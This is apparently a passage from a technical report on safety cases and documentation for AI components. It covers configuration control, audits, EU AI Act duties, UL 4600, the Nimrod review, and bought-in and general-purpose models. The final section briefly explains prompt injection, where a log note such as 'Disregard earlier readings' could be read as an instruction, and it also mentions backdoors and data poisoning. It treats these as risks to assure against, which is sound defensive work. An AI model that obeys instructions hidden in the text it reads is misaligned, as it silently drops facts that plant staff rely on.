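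Hawkins builds the safety argument in five fragments as the work products become available, so the team can notice missing evidence early. But the example is illustrative and has far fewer results than SMIRK, and one of its links is hard to check. The selected model reaches the required mean average precision of 0.90 until artificial haze exceeds a level of 0.5. The robustness requirement describes fog only as "low", "medium" or "high", so a reader can't tell which fog levels the model has passed. The haze scale and the fog levels need a shared measure, such as visibility in metres.

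### Configuration control

Links are useful only if the items they connect stay the same or change under known rules. Configuration control sets those rules, including who may change an item and what they must check first. A "baseline" is a set of versions that belong together. The SMIRK team inspected and corrected its requirements and data specification, then baselined both.

For an AI component, a baseline has to include more than the weights. SMIRK's behaviour also depends on:

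- the detector's confidence threshold of 0.448
- the autoencoder's weights and its error threshold of 0.004
- a setting that turns the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres
- the rules that reject impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian
- the code that prepares images and combines the results

If someone changed the confidence threshold to 0.6, the weights file and its hash would stay the same, but the test results would no longer apply. The team should therefore calculate a hash for the whole released package.

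Data are harder to control than code because of their size. SMIRK's data are about 185 gigabytes, while GitHub, which hosts its code, strongly recommends keeping each project below 5 gigabytes. No project partner volunteered to store the data long-term, and the team negotiated at length before the non-profit AI Sweden agreed to host them. Because the code and data are stored in different places, the safety case has to name a version of each. The operator also needs to know who will pay for storage after the project ends.

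The safety case needs its own version number, and each claim should cite a particular version of its evidence rather than "the latest test report". The operator should also keep superseded versions. If a weld leaks in 2035, investigators will want the version of the safety case that was in force when the tool cleared that weld.

### What a change reopens

To find out what a change affects, the team follows the links from the changed item to everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. For the weld tool, this might give:

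| Change | Documents to reopen |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction in a log | That log only |
| Corrected labels in the verification data | Data checks, test report and the claims it supports |
| Corrected labels in the development data | Data checks and, if the developers retrain, the training record, all test reports and the claims they support |
| New confidence threshold | Operating point, test reports and the claims they support |
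| Updated software library | Software baseline, plus the test reports if outputs change on a fixed set of images |
| New type of X-ray machine | Operating domain, data definition and requirements, then almost everything that follows from them |
| Tool becomes the sole reader of most cleared films | Intended use, hazard analysis and requirements, then every claim that depends on them |

The last change can invalidate more of the safety case than retraining does, but it alters no software files, so a system that tracks only code and weights would not detect it.

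A test result can also require developers to revisit earlier documents. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that any failure testers can reproduce during validation invalidates earlier assumptions, so developers must repeat the safety process. Their calculation treats errors as partly random, but a model that fails every time on a particular road marking is failing systematically.

If this method is applied literally, a trivial edit could reopen most of the safety case, and staff might start to avoid useful corrections. Following ONR's 2026 advice to assess changes proportionately can help avoid this. A reviewer can look at each affected document and record "no effect", with a reason. This takes a few minutes for a spelling correction, but for a new X-ray machine the reason would have to include test results.

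### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act makes part of this record a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. Under Article 11, a provider must write technical documentation before it puts the system on the market or into service, and must keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the intended purpose, the system's version and its relation to earlier versions
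- the development process, including any pre-trained models from other companies
- the main design choices, with their reasons and assumptions
- the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data
- human oversight measures and any changes planned in advance
- test methods and measures, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the system's limits, foreseeable unintended outcomes and the risk management system
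- changes over the system's lifetime, the standards applied and the plan for monitoring the system after sale

This covers most of the 2023 nuclear list. It calls for reasons as well as facts, but it doesn't require the provider to link each test to a requirement and a hazard.

The monitoring plan is still compulsory, but the Commission will now issue guidance with a template, due by 2 September 2027, instead of a binding form, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The 2026 amendments also simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

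Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. They differ from the AMLAS logs, in which developers explain how they made the data and the model. The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification. For the weld tool, a sensible entry would include the time, the image, the software version, the tool's marks and the radiographer's decision.

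Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19 requires them to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Organisations that use the system have a similar duty. A missed weld defect may take years to cause a leak, so six months would be far too short. The operator should keep each entry for at least as long as the weld is in service.

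These duties don't yet apply. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026.

A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which contributed to the postponement. They published one such standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

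AI in machinery now follows a separate regulatory route. The online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must add the AI Act's main high-risk requirements, including those on documentation and logs, to the machinery regulation. A supplier of robot arms would therefore look in that regulation for its duties.

### Safety cases and other records

A technical file, a model card and a datasheet can contain many of the same facts as a safety case, but they mainly describe a system, a model or a dataset. A safety case presents an argument that a particular use is acceptably safe.

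Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany trained models. A card covers the model's intended use, its training and test data, its performance for different groups or conditions, and its known limitations. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Annex IV mentions datasheets as a way to describe training data.

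SMIRK's results illustrate the difference:

| Record | Possible entry for SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | The development data contains three of the eight pedestrian figures. |
| Model card | With the safety cage, the component misses 3.2% of pedestrians in single images within 50 m. |
| Technical file | The limit is 7%, and this signed report gives the test method and result. |
| Safety case | A 3.2% miss rate is acceptable on these roads, for stated reasons about braking distance, repeated misses and the driver. |

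Someone could complete the first three entries accurately for a dangerous system. The last entry is a claim that a reader can dispute, for example by pointing out that misses in successive frames are not independent. A technical file comes closest to a safety case because it must show compliance and describe how the provider manages risk. But a provider can organise it by legal heading, without connecting each result to the hazard it is meant to control.

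A safety case can cite a datasheet as context and a signed test report as evidence instead of rewriting them. Copying figures by hand risks errors. In the SMIRK paper, the number of misses within 50 metres with the safety cage is 2,972 in one table and 2,927 in another, and the other totals support 2,927. If software fills in each number and limit from a single controlled file, a correction reaches every document, and a test can't use a limit of 3% when the requirement is 1%.

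## How the record is audited

An audit is a check of records against stated criteria by someone who didn't produce them. For an AI component, the auditor has three separate things to find out:

- Presence: does each required document exist?
- Accuracy: is its content true?
- Support: if the content is true, does it justify the claim in the safety case?

SMIRK's test report, for example, exists and may well give accurate figures, but it does not support the claim that the system meets the written requirement for repeated misses, because it used a looser limit. An auditor who only checked that the documents AMLAS calls for were present would have missed this.

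A clerk with a checklist can confirm that the required records exist. Checking that they are accurate requires access to the data, the model and the people who worked on them. Judging whether they support the claims in the safety case takes someone who understands both the application and the statistics. Each step takes more effort than the last, so a hurried audit tends to stop after confirming that the records exist.

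### Who checks, and what they can demand

| Who | Usual access | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in the same company but outside the project | All files and staff | Can refuse to approve the work, though senior managers may overrule them |
| Independent safety assessor hired by the company | Whatever the contract allows | Can report faults or decline to endorse the safety case |
| Certification body | What the applicant submits, plus visits | Can withhold a certificate |
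| Regulator | Whatever the law entitles it to see | Can refuse permission or stop an activity |

In-house reviewers see the most but have the strongest reasons to agree with their colleagues. A regulator has less reason to agree, but its inspectors have time to read only a sample of a large safety case. British nuclear inspectors can enter a site and require documents. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, market authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and datasets, but can get its source code only if other checks have proved insufficient.

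IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, bases the required independence of the assessor on the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 on which higher levels require more reliable protection. The assessor may be an independent person, department or organisation, depending on the level. The testing and certification company Intertek (2026) warns that many engineers misunderstand this rule, and that an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 may not be at SIL 3. It also says it is a common misconception that the assessment is a final audit after the engineering is complete. A late audit is particularly expensive for an AI component, because a fault in the labels means relabelling, retraining and testing again.

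A certification body can also make voluntary guidance compulsory for a particular project. After applicants proposed aircraft systems containing neural networks, the European regulator, EASA, issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). It requires the applicant to show compliance with each applicable objective in EASA's first concept paper on machine learning. The demands depend on how critical the system is.

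### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a standard for assessing the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its first edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), sets criteria for an acceptable safety case but doesn't prescribe a design process. For example, a company must keep a hazard log but may use any reasonable method to find hazards.

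Each clause contains a requirement, followed by prompts that list topics to consider. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the prompts have four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. The topics include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black tarmac. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, describes the prompts as "Did you think of that?" items, and companies can skip those that don't matter for their vehicle.

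Prompt lists can help a team find conditions it left out of the operating domain. A list for the weld-reading tool might include water inside the pipe, a weld that someone has already repaired, and two welds in one image. The team would have to address each item or explain why it doesn't apply, and an assessor could challenge the explanation. Prompt lists can also have gaps. The third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its prompt lists as non-exhaustive and its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

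The Underwriters Laboratories standard specifies some of the evidence required for AI components. Under the draft that went to a vote, a company that claims acceptable perception performance must report at least the false negative and false positive rates, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). A safety case that covered only missed detections would therefore be incomplete. But the standard sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case therefore has to define what "safe" means.

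UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks for the whole vehicle, which makes it harder to hide a large total behind many small figures. If a car has 200 hazards and each causes a death once in a billion hours, together they cause a death every 5 million hours.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains that experts within the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment of the safety case, while an independent assessor mainly audits completeness and traceability. The people who judge most of the case's accuracy and support are therefore the ones most likely to share its assumptions, which makes this arrangement weaker than the reverse. The independent assessor may also be a company employee, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm.

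The assessor's report states how far the company has met UL 4600 but not what the safety case contains, and the company can keep the result private. So an outsider who learns that a vehicle conforms to the standard still doesn't know how much risk its maker accepted.

### Objectives that scale with criticality

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) gives auditors a different kind of list in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. It contains 44 objectives: 19 for the model with its software and hardware, 11 for the architecture around it, and 14 for the whole product. All of them apply to every system. A system's criticality changes how much effort and evidence each objective needs, and an appendix illustrates this with two levels, "Basic" and "Very High":

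| Objective | Activities at Basic | Examples added at Very High |
|---|---|---|
| Data is acquired and controlled appropriately | Document how the team acquired the data; prevent accidental changes | Prevent unauthorised changes; check outside data for poisoning |
| Data captures the required behaviour | Document how the data relate to the operating domain; check typical samples | Check outliers and rare but important events |
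| The model meets its functional requirements | Test it | Have an independent party test it against formal test cases |
| Performance is measured objectively | Use common measures such as precision and recall | Use an independent dataset |

If a team doesn't use a technique that could plausibly have added confidence, the Club wants the team to record the omission and the reason for it, which has to be very strong for a highly critical system. An independent reviewer can then judge whether the remaining evidence is enough.

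The Club has less confidence in the two-level illustration than in the objectives, which it acknowledges still rest more on theory than on practice. Some of the allocations are doubtful for the weld tool. Basic doesn't require the team to check for rare but important events, such as weld defects. It also doesn't require an independent dataset, so the tool's reported score could be too optimistic. The Club intends Basic for situations of little consequence, such as a component that a highly reliable system monitors. An auditor should ask for evidence that the radiographer provides that protection before accepting a Basic audit of the tool as a second reader.

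### An audit of one training record

Suppose an assessor audits the training record for a new version of the weld tool. All figures in this example are invented. The developers wrote 200 log entries. Their development data contain 3,000 images, 400 labelled "needs repair" and 2,600 labelled "sound".

The assessor reads every entry that could affect a safety requirement, then picks 20 of the others at random so that the developers can't steer the choice. A sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including a wrong entry if one in ten is wrong, but only 18% if one in a hundred is. The assessor checks each entry by opening the files behind it. One entry reads "Removed 40 images of poor quality", and the assessor finds faint cracks in 9 of the 40. The entry is accurate, but the developers have removed some of the difficult cases that the tool will have to handle at the plant.

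Next, the assessor counts part of the dataset again. The data requirement is at least 50 defects in walls over 12 mm, and the developers recorded 52. The assessor finds 52 images in the files but only 41 different defects, because the plant X-rayed some welds twice. The dataset therefore fails the requirement.

To check the labels, the assessor draws 150 images at random from each class and gives them to two radiographers who can't see the original labels. The radiographers disagree with 1 of the "needs repair" labels and 5 of the "sound" ones, and ultrasonic inspection of the welds confirms their readings. Five errors in 150 implies about 87 mislabelled images among the 2,600 in the "sound" class. Since the other class contains only about 400 real defects, roughly 18% of all the defects in the data are labelled "sound". The sample's overall error rate of 2% (6 in 300) is therefore a poor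 measure of how many defects are mislabelled. The true number of mislabelled defects could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 200, but even 30 would justify checking the whole "sound" class.

The assessor then reruns the final evaluation. The testers reported that the tool found 29 of 29 defects in the verification data, but the released package finds only 28. The testers used a confidence threshold of 0.30, and the release uses 0.35. With one miss, the tool no longer meets the plant's detection standard on a test of this size. The assessor also counts the results with a separate script, because rerunning the developers' script would repeat any mistake in it, such as treating a defect as found when the tool had marked a different part of the film.

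The deployed weights are quick to check. The assessor calculates the hash of the whole package on the workstation that the radiographers use and compares it with the hash in the record. Hashing the developers' archive copy instead would show only that the archive hadn't changed.

Finally, the assessor interviews the labellers one at a time. The data definition requires two radiographers to judge each film separately. The labellers explain that they discussed the difficult films together to save time, so they may have shared mistakes that separate readings would have exposed. The files contain only two columns of matching answers, although unusually high agreement on borderline films would have been a clue that they had conferred. The assessor can also ask how many films they read in an hour, and whether they could see the plant's original decision on each weld.

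Interviews are harder to arrange when online crowdworkers labelled the data, and the written record may also be less complete. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found a correlation of −0.38 between crowdsourced labelling and the completeness of a dataset's documentation.

### How complete published documentation is

The weld tool's record would have passed a checklist audit, because every document was in place. Published studies of AI documentation mostly use checklists, in which researchers list the items they expect and count how many are publicly available.

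Studies of medical devices are the closest match to the weld tool, since many of these devices analyze images. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. About 77% were for radiology. Six team members extracted the information using a shared codebook and settled disagreements by discussion.

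| Item | Share of devices with no public figure or description |
|---|---|
| Study design | 47% |
| Sample size | 53% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 72% |
| Sensitivity (the share of real cases that the device finds) | 76% |
| Number of study sites | 82% |
| Demographic characteristics of the patients | 96% |

Reporting hasn't improved in every respect. Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before 2021 with later ones and found that the share with test or validation data online rose from 2% to 28%, while the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that a device correctly identifies as healthy).

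*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 healthcare products out of 55 points, with results from 6% to 61%. All 14 manufacturers specified the product's inputs and outputs, but only 3 documented how people had annotated the data. Buyers of the other 11 products would have no public information about annotation, the step that caused the most serious faults in the weld example.

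These figures describe only what the public can see. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* found that 1,227 FDA decision summaries averaged 11 pages, whereas the agency's reviewers work from the manufacturer's confidential submission. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, which draws on experience of developing such devices, argues that people sometimes mistake limited transparency for weak validation. If a summary omits the sample size, a hospital can't judge the test, but the FDA may have examined it closely. FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example of a public summary with a model card, which would give buyers more information if manufacturers adopted it.

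Model cards also have gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on 11 categories with three levels of completeness. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% listed out-of-scope uses and about 20% covered interpretability. A gap in a card is more worrying than a gap in an FDA summary, because a regulator may not hold a fuller file on the model.

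There is much less evidence about whether the records are accurate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites 2023 research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what their models achieved in independent use. A completeness score can't reveal such a gap, because a card gets full credit for including an accuracy figure even if the figure is inflated.

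### Nimrod and confirmation bias

The RAF Nimrod lost in 2006 had a safety case. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The aircraft later caught fire in flight when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

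The Nimrod safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", according to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the safety case gave a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing safety.

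The assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Critics argue that safety cases encourage this bias because their writers start from the claim that the system is safe and then collect support for it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins review the objections to safety cases and find this one credible. They reject some others, such as the complaint that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, which is not always true.

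An AI component is particularly open to this bias because the correct answers are themselves human judgements. Suppose the weld tool misses 2 of 29 defects in its final test. The developers re-examine those two films, decide that neither defect really needed repair, and report a perfect score on the remaining 27. They may be right about both films, but they didn't re-examine the 27 successes or the "sound" films, where the same scrutiny might have turned up more misses. A fair review would cover all the labels, and the reviewers wouldn't know which ones the tool got wrong.

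Haddon-Cave blamed the way people prepared the Nimrod safety case, and concluded that one drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Defenders of safety cases can cite this judgement, but nobody can test it, and critics could reply that a method that depends so heavily on its users' attitude is a weak safeguard. The usual remedy is independent challenge, but Nimrod shows that appointing an independent reviewer isn't enough. The reviewer also has to choose the samples, inspect the data and report to someone who can stop the project.

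A second remedy is to write the counter-arguments into the safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for Britain's defence research laboratory while at Adelard, call these "defeaters" and distinguish two kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. For the weld tool, it might be that the tool missed 9 of 30 defects in a new set of films.
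- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it to be false. It might be that the labellers worked together, so the test labels may contain shared mistakes.

The developers then have to answer each defeater. They could answer the doubt about the labels by having two new radiographers read the films separately and then repeating the test. They add the new claims and evidence to the safety case, so a later reader can see both the objection and the reply. Reviewers can go further and write a counter-case, which is an argument meant to refute the claim.

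Bloomfield and colleagues discussed their templates at two workshops with outside experts, but didn't measure whether defeaters reduce bias. They describe combining several doubts into one level of confidence as a research topic. A developer could list only the doubts that are easy to answer, so it is better if someone who gains nothing from approval writes at least some of them.

An operator could test its reviewers by planting faults in a copy of the safety case. If the reviewers find 6 of 10 planted faults and 9 real ones, they appear to catch about 60%. That suggests there are about 15 real faults, with 6 still undiscovered. This estimate holds only if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. A hazard that nobody thought of is probably harder to find than an altered number, so more than 6 real faults are likely to remain undiscovered.

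## Bought-in and general-purpose models

So far, the developers of the weld-reading tool have worked for the plant, so an assessor could open their files and interview their labellers. A plant that buys the tool from a supplier may not have that access, and a plant that builds on a large language model almost certainly won't. The operator still needs an adequate safety case, so it must work out which of the five statements it can write and what evidence could replace the rest.

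### What a buyer can write

| Statement | What the buyer can write | What depends on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | All of it | Whether the licence allows the use |
| Requirements | All of them | How far the supplier can adjust the model to meet them |
| Operating domain | The conditions at the plant | Which conditions the training data covered |
| Data | Definitions of the plant's inputs and outputs, and requirements for its own test data | The source, labels and gaps of the training data |
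| Training | The version it accepted, its own settings and any further training it did | Almost everything else |

The intended use, requirements and operating domain describe the job and the plant, so the buyer usually knows more about them than the supplier. A buyer that writes them before approaching suppliers can check each product against them, rather than adjusting them to suit a product.

The data statement is harder, because the buyer's definition of a defect may differ from the one the model learned. Suppose the supplier's labellers marked a pore as needing repair if it was wider than 2 mm, but the plant's limit is 1.5 mm. The tool will then tend to accept every pore between the two limits. A one-line description of the labels from the supplier would reveal this mismatch, but a test could miss it. If such pores make up 3% of the plant's defects, a random test set of 29 defects has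 a 41% chance of containing none of them, and the tool could pass with a perfect score.

### The intelligent customer

ONR expects an operator that buys AI to act as an "intelligent customer", which means understanding a product well enough to specify it, judge it and use it safely. In its 2026 findings, ONR says these skills are currently limited in the nuclear sector. How much skill an operator needs depends on how much the plant relies on the component for protection. A plant that buys AI as a second reader of weld inspection data might manage with one trained engineer and a consultant, but if the AI is the only reader, the plant needs staff who can challenge the supplier's test results.

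Legal accountability stays with the operator, so a supplier's refusal to share its data doesn't excuse a gap in the safety case. ONR warns that intellectual property may become an obstacle when a buyer asks for evidence that a component meets its requirements. The supplier has good reason to protect its data, since a competitor with the same labelled radiographs could build the same tool. ONR advises buyers to consider these matters early in dealings with suppliers, which is sensible because a buyer's bargaining position is strongest before it signs the contract.

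ONR also wants rigorous, continuing records of origin (provenance) for all third-party data, models and software, and strict, continuing checks on suppliers. One supplier may depend on several others. For example, a company that sells a weld tool might have started from public weights, trained them on films from a second company and bought its labels from a third. An operator that asks only the seller where the model came from may get an honest but incomplete answer.

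ONR describes both the weld system and the sludge system in its 2026 project as developed in-house, so its advice on suppliers is based more on discussion than on a worked example of a purchase.

### What EU law requires model providers to document

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the model's provider to document it for three groups of readers, who receive very different amounts:

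| Reader | What the provider must supply | What the reader doesn't automatically get |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, design choices, training method, computing power and evaluation results; the type, origin, quantity and selection of the data; checks for unsuitable or biased data | The data themselves |
| Companies that build the model into a system | Capabilities and limits, acceptable uses, formats and instructions for integration; the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated them | The quantity of data, the detailed selection method and the reasons for design choices |
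| The public | A summary of the training content | Most of the detail that the other two groups receive |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. It includes a standard form that marks which items go to which reader. Companies that sign the Code agree to answer further requests from system builders, normally within 14 days. The Act lets providers protect trade secrets when they inform system builders. It also exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties to authorities and system builders, unless the model poses "systemic risk". A plant that downloads such a model may therefore have the weights but very little documentation.

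For models with systemic risk, signatories also give the AI Office a safety and security report, which must address four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. None of these covers how often the model misreads a plant's maintenance logs.

A plant may have no right to the documents meant for system builders. If it buys a finished tool, the documents go to the tool's maker. If it is in Britain and builds a tool only for its own use there, the Act gives it no right to them, and it would have to ask for the same information in its contract. Annex IV requires a company that builds a high-risk system for the EU to describe data that the model's provider may have described only in general terms.

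### The public summaries and their enforcement

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format of the public summary. *Just in time*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the template as a minimal baseline that requires less disclosure for some material, such as licensed data. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) describes the result as an aggregate view of the training data without precise detail.

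A completed summary gives a broad size range for the data, the date collection ended and yes-or-no answers about categories of source, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an online dataset of the summaries. A plant could learn from this that a provider used text from the web, but not whether that text included engineering logs, or how many.

The duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 for models already on the market when the duty began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search found five summaries by 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 39 by the start of enforcement. The Lab graded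 38 of them, mostly at C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, and thought that about 20 models still lacked a summary.

The Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page gives a count of 80 summaries and cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance, with fines possible. The growth from 5 to 80 suggests that the deadline had some effect. But the grades suggest that many providers meet the duty with very general statements, and the template allows much of this.

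### How much leading developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 leading developers on 100 items of public information, 20 of them about data. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The drop since 2024 is partly due to changes in the index, which revised its items and added companies, and partly due to companies disclosing less. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power used to build its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

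Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with computing power and the use and effects of their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Without that information, a buyer can't tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had already seen the answers in training.

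Scores varied widely between companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, and averaged 78. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all fell in the middle group. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish their models' weights but averaged 30, so companies that release weights aren't necessarily open about other things. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, so a signature is weak evidence that a company is open about its data.

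The index measures what companies publish, and a customer may be able to see more under a confidentiality agreement. Its results are still a reason to consider documentation when choosing a model for a plant. For a simple task such as summarising text, a well-documented but somewhat less capable model may be easier to justify than the most capable one available.

### Substitutes for the missing records

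A contract is the cheapest substitute. The plant can ask for the label definitions, a list of known failures, notice before any update, and continued access to the version it tested. ONR also wants arrangements with suppliers to support secure and traceable updates. But a right to information doesn't guarantee that the information is true, and the plant could claim damages only after a leak had happened. A large AI company may also offer only its standard terms, because a nuclear plant is a very small customer.

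An independent assessor could also inspect the supplier's data in confidence and report the conclusions. This suits a specialised supplier that is more worried about its competitors than its customers. For the weld tool, an assessor could check how many defects the data contain in each range of wall thickness without giving the plant any of the films.

Existing assessments of general-purpose models mostly do not test the specific use that a safety case covers. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which the British and American AI safety institutes tested the model's biological, cyber and software-development capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. A plant that intends to use the model to summarise logs needs a separate test of how well it does that task.

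The plant's own testing gives the most relevant evidence, because it uses the plant's own films or logs. The supplier has never seen these, so overlap with the training data isn't a concern as long as the plant doesn't send them to a service that trains on customers' inputs. However, a plant that knows nothing about the training data has to test every part of its operating domain equally, which takes a lot of test data. Testing the weld tool separately in five ranges of wall thickness, for instance, would take at least 145 defects. If the supplier disclosed that it had few films of thick pipes, the plant could concentrate its testing on thick pipes. Testing is also unlikely to find a backdoor.

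The last substitute is to design the system so that the model can do less harm. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose AI keeps it stable in flight. A simple monitor limits how sharply the AI can change direction, which reduces the AI's contribution to collision risk and may ease the assurance demands on the model. This approach needs no cooperation from the supplier, but it does need something to check the output against. Habli and colleagues point out that software usually can't tell at runtime whether an image classifier is right, because it doesn't have the correct answer. The plant could also give the model no credit in the safety case, but then it has to show that everything else is sufficient.

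A careful buyer would probably combine all four. The safety argument should rest mainly on testing and system design, because the operator controls both. Contracts matter most for updates, since an update can suddenly invalidate earlier test results.

### A language model that summarises maintenance logs

Adelard lists summarising plant data for operators among the possible nuclear uses of generative AI. Suppose a plant wants a language model to summarise the maintenance logs of its cooling pumps. A log might hold 200 entries for one pump in a year, and one of them might read "bearing 8 degrees hotter than usual after restart, keep an eye on it". If the summary omits that entry, the plant may postpone an inspection and the pump may fail when it is needed. A statement of intended use could be:

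- **Task:** the tool takes one pump's log entries from the past 12 months and returns up to 20 points, each with the number of the entry it comes from.
- **Users:** maintenance planners who have trained on examples of omitted and invented facts.
- **People at risk:** workers and members of the public who depend on the pump for cooling in an emergency.
- **Decision:** which entries a planner looks at first when preparing the weekly plan. The planner also has the inspection schedule and the engineers' own requests.
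- **Authority:** information only. The tool can't postpone, close or reorder any job.
- **Excluded uses:** justifying a postponed inspection, investigating an incident, or answering questions about how to operate the pump.
- **Expected benefit:** planners notice more recurring faults than they do by reading the logs alone.

The plant can write all of this without knowing anything about the model's training. The statement also rules out most of what the model can do, so the software should enforce it, for instance by giving planners a button for each pump instead of a free-text box.

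### Where the method for narrow models breaks

AMLAS assumes that a team trains a model for one task. The plant's first difficulty with the log tool is writing measurable requirements. A weld either has a defect that needs repair or it doesn't, but two good planners would write different summaries of the same log. The plant can partly solve this by having two engineers separately read each test log and list the facts that any summary must include. Testers can then count omissions. To show with 95% confidence that the tool includes at least 99% of such facts, they would need to check 299 facts and find no omissions. These facts should come from many logs, because one long log could cause several omissions at once.

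Invented facts need a separate requirement. Software can confirm that each entry number in the summary exists, but not that the summary reports the entry correctly. For example, the summary could change "no leak found" to "leak found", or the reverse.

The operating domain is also hard to write as a table of ranges. The plant can specify the type of pump, the language and the length of the log, but the risk often comes from the wording of an entry. An engineer might write "Disregard earlier readings, gauge was faulty" as a note about the gauge, and the model might treat it as an instruction and omit every earlier entry. Prompt injection is the deliberate version, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the behaviours that emerge only in tests resembling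 real deployment.

The data and training stages contain almost nothing about the model itself, but the plant still has its own material to document. In retrieval-augmented generation, ordinary search software finds the relevant documents and passes them to the model with the user's request. Habli and colleagues would justify this arrangement in the part of the safety case that covers the specific purpose. For the log tool, that part would describe the search software, the fixed instructions to the model and the logs. These deserve as much attention as training data, because the model can't summarise an entry that the search failed to find.

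Verification has to allow for varying output, because many language models choose their words partly at random and can summarise the same log differently each time. If the tool omits the hot bearing in 5% of runs, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time, and ten runs will reveal it only about 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier may change a model outside the system owner's control, so the tested version may no longer exist. The plant can avoid this by running downloaded weights on its own computers and checking their hash. With a hosted model, it can only repeat a fixed set of tests at regular intervals and after every announced update.

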